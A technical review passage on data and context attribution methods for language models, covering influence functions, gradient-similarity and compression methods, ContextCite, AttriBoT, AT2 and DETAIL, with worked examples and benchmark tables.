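A large dataset doesn't guarantee a small error, though. If a model estimates a separate mean for a rare group with four members, the formula is still off by a quarter for those members, however many other examples the dataset contains. Something similar could happen with a fact that only a few documents state.

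Removing several examples at once also increases the error. Removing both 3 and 10 changes the mean by −2.5, but the separate predictions, +0.25 and −1.5, add up to −1.25. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects on linear models.

Estimating the change in the query's loss from the change in the parameters adds another error, because the formula uses only the loss's slope at the starting point. For a query of 1, removing the number 10 lowers the loss from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4, and the formula predicts −4.5. For a query of 3, the formula predicts a change of −1.5, which would make the loss negative. The loss is actually 0.5 both before and after, because θ moves from 4 to 2, passing the minimum at 3 and ending equally far from it.

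### What the curvature is for

An example's gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how much moving the parameters would raise the loss on the other examples. Removing one example moves the parameters little in directions where that loss curves steeply, but the same pull can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

Koh and Liang show the effect of the inverse Hessian with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. This was an artefact of the pixel values, which are never negative and so can't produce a negative dot product between two images. When they included the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

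Koh and Liang also used the formula to debug a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data contained 24 children, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was hard to identify from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children's scores were 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients.

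### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes a loss with well-defined second derivatives and parameters at a minimum where the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a classifier that violates the first assumption because its loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. The second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. Rounding off the corner for the calculation fixed this, and the predicted and actual changes then had a correlation of 0.95.

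The other two assumptions are harder to defend. Developers rarely train a neural network all the way to a minimum, so ∇R isn't zero and further training would change the parameters even if no example were removed. The Hessian can also have flat or negatively curved directions. A curvature of 0.001 becomes a factor of 1,000 in the inverse, and a curvature of zero has no inverse. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, note that the matrix isn't invertible when a model has more parameters than training examples, which is common.

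One standard repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is derived by treating the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and never has negative curvature. In practice, researchers often build it from products of the training examples' gradients. The other standard repair, damping, adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In the four-number example, λ = 0.1 changes the prediction from −1.5 to −1.36. A very large λ makes the Hessian's effect negligible, and the score becomes proportional to the dot product of the two gradients.

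These repairs make the formula computable but change what it estimates. Zhu and Cangelosi review evidence that damped scores on neural networks can differ from the results of retraining and still agree with another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the result of training the existing model a little further to raise its loss on the example, with penalties that keep its parameters and other outputs close to their original values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) checks its estimates against this quantity instead of against retraining.

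Koh and Liang tested their scores on a network that had not converged and found a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a model with billions of parameters.

### Where the cost comes from

Even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, would have a Hessian with about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian by directly computing, for each query, the product of its inverse and the query's gradient. They then take the dot product of that vector with each training example's gradient.

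LiSSA is one way to compute that product. It starts from the query's gradient v and repeats the update r ← v + (I − H)r, where I is the identity matrix. Each step estimates H from a few random examples, so LiSSA never builds the full matrix. After enough steps, r settles at H⁻¹v, provided that the loss is scaled so that the updates don't grow. Zhu and Cangelosi caution that each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient and that accurate results often require thousands of steps.

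Even if the inverse required no computation, the method would still need a gradient for every training example. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Storing them all takes enormous space, and recomputing them for each batch of queries takes enormous time.

### Leaving the curvature out

Gradient similarity skips the Hessian and scores an example by the dot product ∇L(q)·∇L(z). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives this score from a single training step. Plain gradient descent on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. This changes the query's loss by about −η∇L(q)·∇L(z), so a positive dot product means the step lowered the query's loss.

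*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up the changes in the query's loss over all the training steps that used the example. If every step used exactly one example, the scores of all the examples would add up to the total change in the query's loss during training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares this to integrated gradients, whose token scores add up to the total change in the output.

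Real training doesn't work one example at a time. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, that would be far too slow, so each step averages the gradients of a whole batch, and most training also carries momentum over from earlier steps. The practical version of TracIn uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

score of z = Σ_c η_c ∇L(q, θ_c)·∇L(z, θ_c),

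where c runs over the checkpoints. This treats each example as if training used it once between one checkpoint and the next, and the gradient at a checkpoint may differ from the gradient when training actually reached the example.

The cost is one gradient per example per checkpoint, with no inverse to compute. In the largest test of gradient similarity in the LoRIF experiments, Li and colleagues applied it to the final checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset.)

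### Splitting the curvature into factors

K-FAC keeps the curvature but uses the structure of a network's layers to simplify it. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For one token, the gradient of those weights is the product of two lists, the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and slopes vary independently, so it can store a small matrix for each and invert the two separately.

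One layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so it has 2.4 million weights. The full curvature block for that layer would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while K-FAC's two small matrices have 10 million in total. K-FAC ignores curvature between different layers.

EK-FAC corrects part of the error from the independence assumption. It keeps the directions that the two small matrices imply but measures how much the gradients vary along each one. This takes another pass over the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the correction in their tests and used plain K-FAC.

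*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, the first use of influence functions on language models of that size. The models were pretrained but had not yet been fine-tuned into chat assistants. The scores therefore help explain how a model first became able to produce a response, but not why the finished assistant preferred one response to another.

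Smaller tests help explain why EK-FAC displaced older approximations. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared methods on a language model with fewer than 2 million analysed parameters. Arnoldi iteration, which approximates the inverse from its most important directions, gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples. Ignoring the attention layers cut EK-FAC's run time per pair from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds but also lowered its accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

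EK-FAC remains slow to query, because it stores only the curvature and has to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries.

### Compressing the gradients

Another family of methods computes each training gradient once and stores a short version of it. Multiplying a gradient by a random matrix P with r rows reduces it to r numbers, each a random weighted sum of all the original entries. Dot products between gradients approximately survive this compression, so the influence formula can run entirely on the short versions:

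score of z = (P∇L(q))ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L(z)).

With r = 4,096, for example, the matrix to invert has 17 million entries instead of 15 quadrillion.

TRAK uses this approach and averages over several trained models or checkpoints. It also treats the model as approximately linear in its parameters, and the method's effectiveness depends on how well that approximation fits, according to *TRAK* (2023). The paper demonstrates the method on ImageNet classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and the image-text model CLIP. All of these are far smaller than current language models.

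Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri note that compression can be the bottleneck. Projecting a gradient takes about r times as much computation as calculating it, and the random matrix can take more memory than the model. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri instead keep a random subset of the gradient's entries. This did about as well as a random projection at finding mislabelled examples for RoBERTa, an older language model. On one dataset, the subset scored 0.842 and the projection scored 0.844.

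LoGRA, a 2024 method, projects each layer's gradient with less computation. Because the gradient is a matrix, LoGRA can shrink its rows and columns separately, using two small random matrices instead of one enormous one. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used on their 8-billion-parameter model and its 365 million passages, projects gradients the same way. It estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the queries, and rescales each gradient to length 1.

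The rescaling prevents an example from scoring high just because its gradient is large, which can happen with any dot product. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few outlying training examples have very large gradients, which leads to overestimates of their influence. For example, if the query's gradient is (1, 0) and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (10, 30), their dot products with the query are 1 and 10, even though the second gradient points mostly in another direction. An example like the second can appear at the top of the ranking for many unrelated queries. After rescaling, the scores are 1 and 0.32, so the first example ranks higher.

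Some examples really do have large effects, and rescaling hides this. Of the four numbers, removing 10 moves the mean the most. If every gradient had length 1, each number would score either +1 or −1, so 10 would seem to matter no more than 3. Rescaled scores are therefore better for finding examples specific to a query than for estimating how much the query's loss would change.

### What current scale looks like

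LoRIF compresses the stored gradients a second time by approximating each layer's compressed gradient matrix as a few columns multiplied by a few rows. With just one column and one row, a 768-by-192 matrix is stored as 960 numbers instead of 147,456. LoRIF also records the curvature only along the directions in which the training gradients vary most.

The most extreme version keeps only about a third of a typical gradient's squared size on GPT-2 small. Li and colleagues use it anyway because the space it saves allows a much milder first compression. For a given amount of storage, the milder first compression improved attribution more than storing each gradient accurately did.

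The comparison used GPT-2 small, with 232,585 training examples and 487 queries. The last column is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is 1 if summing the examples' scores perfectly ranks the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data.

| Method | Curvature | Storage | Time to score all queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
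| TrackStar | From compressed gradients | 575 GiB | 241 seconds | 0.26 |
| LoGRA | From compressed gradients | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, large | Main directions only | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, small | Main directions only | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC | Factored | 2 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |

Gradient similarity and LoGRA use the same amount of storage here and differ mainly in how they treat curvature. The increase in score from 0.06 to 0.31 is good evidence that curvature matters, at least for predicting the results of retraining on this model. EK-FAC scores highest but takes hundreds of times as long. Its 2 GiB of storage holds only curvature statistics, while the other storage figures are for stored gradients.

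The largest LoRIF experiment used Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, each cut to 512 tokens. Preparing the stored gradients took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, and scoring 1,000 queries then took 4 to 14 minutes. The highest-quality version used about 1.3 TiB of storage, compared with 1.8 TiB for LoGRA. When Li and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples, the probability of the query's answer rose 2.2 times as much with LoRIF's rankings as with LoGRA's.

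LoRIF has been applied to the largest model, TrackStar has covered the most training examples, and EK-FAC has been the most accurate in a direct comparison on a small model. Li and colleagues leave attribution over a full pretraining corpus to future work. Sindlinger and colleagues trained much smaller models, on up to 5.6 billion tokens, but scored only samples of about 5 million sentences to limit computation.

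### Retraining many times, or following one run

Datamodels require retraining. The analyst trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits the same kind of surrogate model as LIME. Training examples replace words, and a full training run replaces each run of the model. Each example's coefficient is its score. The number of coefficients grows with the dataset, so a large dataset can require many training runs.

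Data Shapley computes Shapley values with the training examples as players, which also takes many training runs, even with sampling. The values usually measure how much an example contributes to the model's overall performance rather than its effect on one query. Li and colleagues considered repeated retraining on subsets of the data feasible for GPT-2 small but not for their 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

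SOURCE and MAGIC follow the path of a training run instead. The final parameters come from a chain of updates, each of which depends on the weights of the examples in its batch. Differentiating through that chain gives the effect of a small change in an example's weight, even if the run didn't end at a minimum. SOURCE approximates the chain by combining this idea with the influence function. Zhu and Cangelosi describe SOURCE as more accurate when training has several stages or when the choice of optimiser affects which solution training reaches. Sindlinger and colleagues expect both methods to be closer to the leave-one-out effect, but didn't test them because they scale poorly to many queries.

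These methods can disagree even without approximation error, because they estimate different things. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and trains on two copies of the number 4, with a learning rate that moves θ all the way to each example. The query is also 4. The first copy lowers the query's loss from 8 to 0, and the second changes nothing. In this table, a positive score means the example lowered the loss.

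| Method | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
| Influence function | 0 | 0 |
| Differentiating through the run | 0 | 0 |
| TracIn, with exact changes in loss | 8 | 0 |
| Datamodels, including each copy with probability ½ | 4 | 4 |
| Data Shapley, applied to this query | 4 | 4 |

Deleting either copy would do no harm, so a score of zero is right for deciding whether to delete one. It would be a strange basis for paying the two people who supplied them. TracIn's scores correctly describe this training run, but they would swap if the copies had arrived in the opposite order.

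### Starting from the query

The influence formula gives the same number if the query and the training example are swapped, because the Hessian is symmetric. One can therefore train the model a little on the query and measure how the loss on each training example changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the query more likely and the other to make it less likely. They score each training example by the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. This requires no gradients for the training examples at query time, but every new query needs another pass over the training data.

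They tested the method on small models similar to GPT-2, one of which they trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts. After one more training step on the method's top 20 examples, the probability of the query text changed by 77% on average, compared with 10% for TrackStar and 68% for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula that doesn't use the model. With only the top example, BM25 did better, at 159% against 134%. Both the method's scores and this measure ignore whether the probability rises or falls, so some of the top examples may have made the text less likely.

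Another method compares what happens inside the model instead of parameter gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe each example by two vectors from one layer of the model: the internal representation of the prompt's last token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation of the response's first token. The score is the cosine similarity between the training example's description and the query's.

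They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with a small set of harmful examples, and traced its harmful responses back to the training data. On average, 99.6% of the ten examples their method ranked highest came from the harmful set, compared with 3.5% for TracIn and 0.1% for the influence function. LESS, which also uses parameter gradients, reached 90.4%, so such gradients can work well on this task. However, the test measures only whether the top-ranked examples came from the harmful set. A method could do well by matching harmful text to harmful text, without estimating how much any one example contributed to the response.

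## How can an example in the prompt be scored as one unit?

The leave-one-out effect gives a whole demonstration one score, so no rule is needed to aggregate token scores. The only remaining choice is how to remove the demonstration.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the source's text from the prompt. Ye and colleagues instead leave the text in place and use an attention mask to hide it from every other token. The two methods would give identical results if the model didn't use token positions, because masked text can't affect anything after it. But deleting a 50-token demonstration moves all the later text 50 positions towards the start, which brings the earlier demonstrations closer to the query. Masking keeps every distance the same but leaves a 50-position gap, which ordinary text doesn't contain.

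The order and position of demonstrations can change a model's accuracy, so a deletion score includes some effect from moving the neighbouring demonstrations. Someone who plans to shorten the prompt will want to include that effect, because the shortened prompt will have it too. Masking better measures how much the demonstration's content contributed, but it requires access to the model's internals, while deletion works with any model that reports the probability of a given text.

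Neither method repairs text that refers to the missing part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage saying that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Demonstrations rarely refer to one another, so this problem mostly affects sentences in a document.

### Removing random sets of sources

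Leave-one-out tests each source with all the others present, so it misses sources that duplicate each other. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random sets of sources instead:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability ½, and run the model on what remains.
3. Record the probability of the original response and convert it to a logit.
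4. After many such runs, fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the logit from which sources were present. Each source's weight in this model is its score.

ContextCite follows LIME's procedure but removes whole sources instead of tokens. LIME provides little usable data on what happens when a whole example is missing. In ContextCite, each source is missing from about half the runs, and all runs have equal weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the runs so that the fit would estimate Shapley values, but that version was worse at finding the most influential sources, especially with few runs.

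In one ContextCite example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit weights for all 98 sentences in the context using only 32 runs. With fewer runs than weights, ordinary least squares would have no unique solution. ContextCite instead uses LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This makes sense if few sources matter, which they checked by removing sentences one at a time. For 95% of the statements in news summaries, no more than 11 sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed. For question answering, no more than 6 did. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

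With 32 runs, attribution with ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The runs can happen in parallel and can be reused for every statement in the response. But leave-one-out takes only 21 runs for a prompt with 20 demonstrations, so ContextCite needs fewer runs only when the list of sources is longer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32 to 256 runs on summarisation and question answering, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini (both from 2024). They measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they removed the top one, three or five sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. Even with 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out. When only one source is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out, which measures exactly that drop, so any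 advantage over it must come from the other tests.

The scores also had practical uses. When a source contained a planted instruction, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. Keeping only the highest-scoring sentences and asking the question again improved Llama-3-8B's answers by up to about 3% on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents. The retained sentences were the ones behind the original answer, right or wrong, so removing the rest probably helped because irrelevant text nearby had sometimes made the model misinterpret the right sentences.

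The table below compares the weights with leave-one-out effects when sources interact. The outputs are invented and are either 1 or 0, except in the first row, where each source adds 1. With many runs and no LASSO penalty, a source's weight is the average output when the source is present minus the average when it is absent.

| How the output depends on the sources | Leave-one-out effect of each | Weight of each |
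|---|---|---|
| Two sources contribute independently | 1 | 1 |
| Two sources, both necessary | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two sources, either one enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| Five sources, any one enough | 0 | 0.06 |

Random removal gives credit to duplicate sources that leave-one-out misses, but the weights are the same whether both sources are necessary or either one is enough. Someone shortening the prompt could safely drop one source only in the second case. With five copies of the same information, even random removal nearly always leaves at least one in place, so the weights are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail in such cases. They suggest holding back a few runs and checking the formula's predictions against them before trusting the scores.

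ContextCite can also miss a source that influences a statement through earlier parts of the response. Suppose a response says that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, and ContextCite keeps the first fixed in every run, so removing the source for the birth year may barely change the second statement's probability.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

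AttriBoT keeps the leave-one-out definition and reduces the cost of computing it. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts.

The first is caching. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing a source therefore doesn't change the results for earlier tokens, so the model can reuse the stored ones. This cuts computation by about half on average and gives the same scores apart from rounding. In practice, it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast.

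Grouping sentences into paragraphs saves more computation. For a document with ten paragraphs, AttriBoT can first remove each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the largest effects, and then score only the sentences in those two. This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the paragraph effects and the sums had a correlation of 0.97. This may depend on the dataset, because if only one sentence in a paragraph matters, the sum and the paragraph's effect will agree regardless of how the other sentences might interact.

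A smaller model from the same family can also score the sources in place of the large one, by computing how likely the large model's response is with and without each source. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. For more accuracy, the small model can filter out most of the sources and the large model can score the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sources included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the large model.

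Together, these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out, and about 30 times as fast as generating the response. AttriBoT needed far less computation than ContextCite to reach the same accuracy. But Liu and colleagues defined accuracy as finding the sources with the largest leave-one-out effects on the large model. ContextCite estimates an average effect over random subsets, so it would fall short of a perfect score on this test even with unlimited runs. The comparison is fair if the goal is to estimate leave-one-out effects, but it doesn't show which quantity is more useful.

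ContextCite and AttriBoT both apply to demonstrations without modification, because a demonstration is another kind of source, though neither method was designed specifically for them. Grouping seems the least safe shortcut for demonstrations, since those of the same task often repeat the same lesson, so a group's effect could be much larger than the sum of its members' effects.

### Learning which attention weights to trust

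When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, which determines how much each token contributes to the head's output. The model already computes these weights, so using them to measure influence takes almost no extra computation. Averaged over all heads, they performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

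Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that the average mixes useful heads with useless ones. In one example about an American football game, a single head attended to the field-goal distances that the answer mentioned, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated text. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

score of source s = Σ_h θ_h A_h(s).

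A_h(s) is the total weight that head h puts on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient θ_h is the same for every prompt. To learn the coefficients, AT2 masks random sets of tokens in a training collection and measures the resulting logits. It then chooses the θ_h that make the summed scores correlate best with those logits.

Training AT2 took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. ContextCite, at 32 runs per response, would reach 64,000 runs after 2,000 responses, so AT2 is worth training only if there are more than 2,000 responses to explain.

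AT2 did about as well as a separate ContextCite model fitted to each response using many removals, on both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Its coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general collection of instructions as when learned from the task itself. AT2 also worked on a reasoning model, where the sources included the model's intermediate thoughts.

AT2 scores a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry trained its coefficients only with single tokens as sources, but the scores still predicted the effects of removing whole sentences well, so adding up token scores can work. Unlike integrated gradients, AT2 is trained to make sums of token scores match the effect of removing many tokens together. It is less clear whether this would carry over to demonstrations, because the tests used documents and reasoning text.

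### Averaging over many sets of demonstrations

To find the demonstrations that help on most queries, researchers build many prompts from random members of a large pool and compare the results.

*Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022) scores each example in two ways. The first, CondAcc, is the average accuracy of the prompts that contain the example. The second adapts datamodels, which were developed for training data, and uses a linear regression to predict the model's outputs from which examples are in the prompt. A plain average overrates an example that happened to appear alongside good ones, and the regression can correct for this.

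CondAcc is close to the score that Nguyen and Wong call in-context influence, the average accuracy with an example minus the average accuracy without it. Suppose an example appears in a fraction p of the prompts, with average accuracy A in those prompts and average accuracy T over all prompts. The average without it is then (T − pA)/(1 − p), so

influence = (A − T)/(1 − p).

T is the same for every example. If every example appears equally often, CondAcc and in-context influence therefore give the same ranking.

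Across five tasks and two models of the time, drawing demonstrations from the top-scoring examples instead of the whole pool raised average accuracy by 7.7% with CondAcc and 6.3% with the regression. The selected examples were not especially varied or especially predictable to the model, which surprised Chang and Jia because other work had recommended both properties.

These methods need only the model's outputs, so they can work on a model whose internals are private, but they require many prompts. At the scale of Nguyen and Wong's experiments, where 400 examples each appear about 30 times, an analyst would need about 600 prompts of 20 demonstrations, and the model would have to answer a whole set of test queries with each prompt. The resulting scores don't show why the model gave a particular answer to a particular query, unless the analyst fits a separate regression to that query.

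### Treating the demonstrations as a small training set

*DETAIL* (2024) scores every demonstration from a single run of the model. It adapts the influence function, which was used to score training examples. The function can't be applied directly to a prompt, because a prompt changes no parameters and so there is nothing to differentiate.

DETAIL gets around this by assuming that the model internally fits a small regression to the demonstrations as it reads them. Earlier theoretical work proved that simplified transformers (the type of network behind most language models) can do this when their parameters have particular values. DETAIL writes out such a regression and applies the influence function to it.

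For each demonstration i, the method takes a hidden vector m_i, the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer. It then finds the coefficients β that best predict the labels y_i from these vectors, by minimising

Σ (m_i β − y_i)² + λ‖β‖².

This is ridge regression. The second term keeps the coefficients small, and λ sets how strongly. The gradient for demonstration i is, apart from a constant factor,

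g_i = m_iᵀ(m_i β − y_i) + λβ.

The query has a hidden vector and a label too, so it has a gradient g_q of the same form. The score is the usual influence formula:

score of i = g_qᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ g_i, where K = Σ m_iᵀ m_i.

A positive score means that the demonstration helps the query get the label y_q.

The score depends on which token and layer supply the hidden vector. Most tokens' vectors describe only part of the demonstration. DETAIL uses the last token before the label, because earlier studies suggest that information flows from the input words towards the label. It takes the vector from a middle layer, where most of that information should have reached the token. The vector also reflects the demonstration's position and everything before it, so reordering the demonstrations changes their scores, while scores from a text-similarity model would stay the same.

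For Llama-2-7B, each hidden vector has 4,096 entries, so the matrix to invert has 4,096 rows, far more than needed to describe 20 demonstrations. Multiplying the vectors by a random matrix can shrink them to 1,000 entries. In theory, this preserves the squared distances between 20 vectors to within about 16%. In the experiments, 1,000 was about the smallest size that didn't reduce accuracy, and it made the calculation about ten times as fast.

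The right value of λ is less certain. DETAIL sets it heuristically, using 1.0 to score demonstrations in language models and 10⁻⁹ to find wrong labels, where it argues that a larger λ would blur the information in the curvature.

#### Finding wrong labels

A demonstration's self-influence is the score it gets when it is also the query. An example with four demonstrations shows why self-influence might reveal wrong labels. In this example, the hidden vector is a single number, 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and the labels are coded the same way. Demonstrations 1 and 2 are correctly labeled positive reviews, demonstration 3 is a positive review wrongly labeled −1, and demonstration 4 is a correctly labeled negative review.

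With λ = 0, the best β is 0.5. The gradient is −0.5 for each correct demonstration and 1.5 for the wrong one, demonstration 3. K is 4, so the self-influence is 0.0625 for each correct demonstration and 0.5625 for the wrong one, nine times as much. For a positive query with the correct label, demonstration 3 scores −0.1875 and the others score 0.0625 each, so only demonstration 3 hurts the prediction.

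The experiment used 100 prompts, each with 20 demonstrations, of which four had wrong labels. Ranking the demonstrations by self-influence found the wrong labels much faster than leave-one-out, which did little better than checking in random order. DETAIL also took about a tenth of the time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to leave-one-out, which measured each demonstration's effect on the loss for one query. A wrong label on a sports story may have no effect on a query about business, in which case a low score would be correct. Self-influence indicates whether a demonstration is inconsistent with the others, which is closer to what someone looking for errors wants to know.

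It's also not obvious why self-influence works here. The toy regression has more demonstrations than coefficients, so it can't fit the wrong label. But a regression with 20 demonstrations, 1,000 coefficients and a λ of 10⁻⁹ can usually fit all 20 labels almost exactly, right or wrong, so the prediction errors that reveal the wrong label in the toy case nearly disappear. The evidence for using self-influence this way therefore comes more from the experiment than from the formula.

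#### Reordering the prompt

Self-influence can also suggest a better order for the demonstrations. In prompts with 20 demonstrations, one of them mislabelled, Vicuna-7B (a chat model from 2023) was generally more accurate when the mislabelled one was near the start or end than when it was in the middle. *DETAIL* used this result to choose an ordering rule for each dataset. For Subj and Rotten Tomatoes, it put the two demonstrations with the highest self-influence first, then the rest in ascending order. For SST-2, it put all the demonstrations in descending order.

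The table gives the change in accuracy compared with a random order, in percentage points. The GPT-3.5 results use an order computed on Vicuna-7B, because GPT-3.5's hidden vectors aren't public.

| Dataset | Vicuna-7B, correct labels | Vicuna-7B, three wrong labels | GPT-3.5, correct labels | GPT-3.5, three wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | +2.1 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| SST-2 | +1.4 | +2.3 | −0.7 | +2.2 |
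| Rotten Tomatoes | +2.4 | +2.9 | +0.8 | +2.8 |

The gains on Vicuna-7B are two to four times their standard errors, so they are probably real. They may be slightly overstated, because the rule differed between datasets and came from a trend on those same datasets. On GPT-3.5, reordering helped only when some labels were wrong. This suggests that the scores are useful for another model mainly for finding bad demonstrations, which are bad for any model.

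The method transferred better when used to choose which demonstrations to keep. With 10 of 20 demonstrations removed, GPT-3.5 was on average 17.9 percentage points more accurate when DETAIL chose the remaining ones than when they were chosen at random. Each test set had only 20 queries, though the experiment was repeated 20 times.

#### Does the model really run a regression?

The theory covers simplified networks with specially chosen parameters, and it doesn't establish that a trained language model learns from its prompt in this way. The experiments also made the assumption easier to satisfy by replacing the labels with letters such as A and B, so the model had to learn the answers from the demonstrations instead of guessing them from the labels' meaning. With ordinary labels, a model might rely more on what it already knows, and the regression would then describe less of its behavior.

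Good results wouldn't prove the assumption either. A model's hidden vectors group similar texts together, so a regression on them could identify helpful and mislabelled demonstrations even if the model used some other procedure. The difference between removing high-scoring and low-scoring demonstrations was larger for Llama-2-13B than for Vicuna-7B. DETAIL attributes this to a better internal optimiser in the larger model, but better hidden vectors would have the same effect. The scores are therefore best treated as useful predictions that need to be tested by removing demonstrations, not as a record of the model's computation.

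### Cost, access and interactions

The table compares how much computation the main methods need for one response, except in the last row, which describes scores for a whole pool of examples.

| Method | Runs of the model | Access needed | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per source, plus one | Probability of a given text | Tests each source with all the others present |
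| AttriBoT | As above, but shorter or on a smaller model | The same, plus cached results and a smaller related model | As for leave-one-out, but grouping assumes the effects add up |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Probability of a given text | Averages over random subsets |
| AT2 | Less than one, after 64,000 for training | Attention weights, and masking during training | Adds up token scores |
| DETAIL | One | Hidden vectors | Only those that the regression captures |
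| CondAcc and datamodels | Hundreds of prompts or more, each with many queries | Answers or outputs | Averages over random companions |

None of these methods gives a score to a pair of demonstrations. *SPEX* (2025) does this by masking random parts of the input, as ContextCite does, but fitting a formula that also has terms for combinations of parts. It uses a Fourier transform, which here means writing the output as a sum of products. Let s₁ be 1 if the first source is absent and −1 if it is present, and define s₂ in the same way for the second source. Then

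- both sources necessary: f = ¼(1 − s₁ − s₂ + s₁s₂)
- either source enough: f = ¼(3 − s₁ − s₂ − s₁s₂)

The two cases have identical terms for the single sources, so ContextCite can't distinguish them, but their terms for the pair have opposite signs.

A prompt with d sources has 2^d terms, so fitting them all is impossible for long prompts. SPEX relies on the finding that nearly all terms are close to zero and that the large ones involve few sources. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up that aims to use fewer runs, SPEX can handle about 1,000 sources, while an earlier framework for scoring interactions couldn't go beyond about 20. Twenty would be enough for many prompts made of demonstrations, but not for a long document split into sentences.

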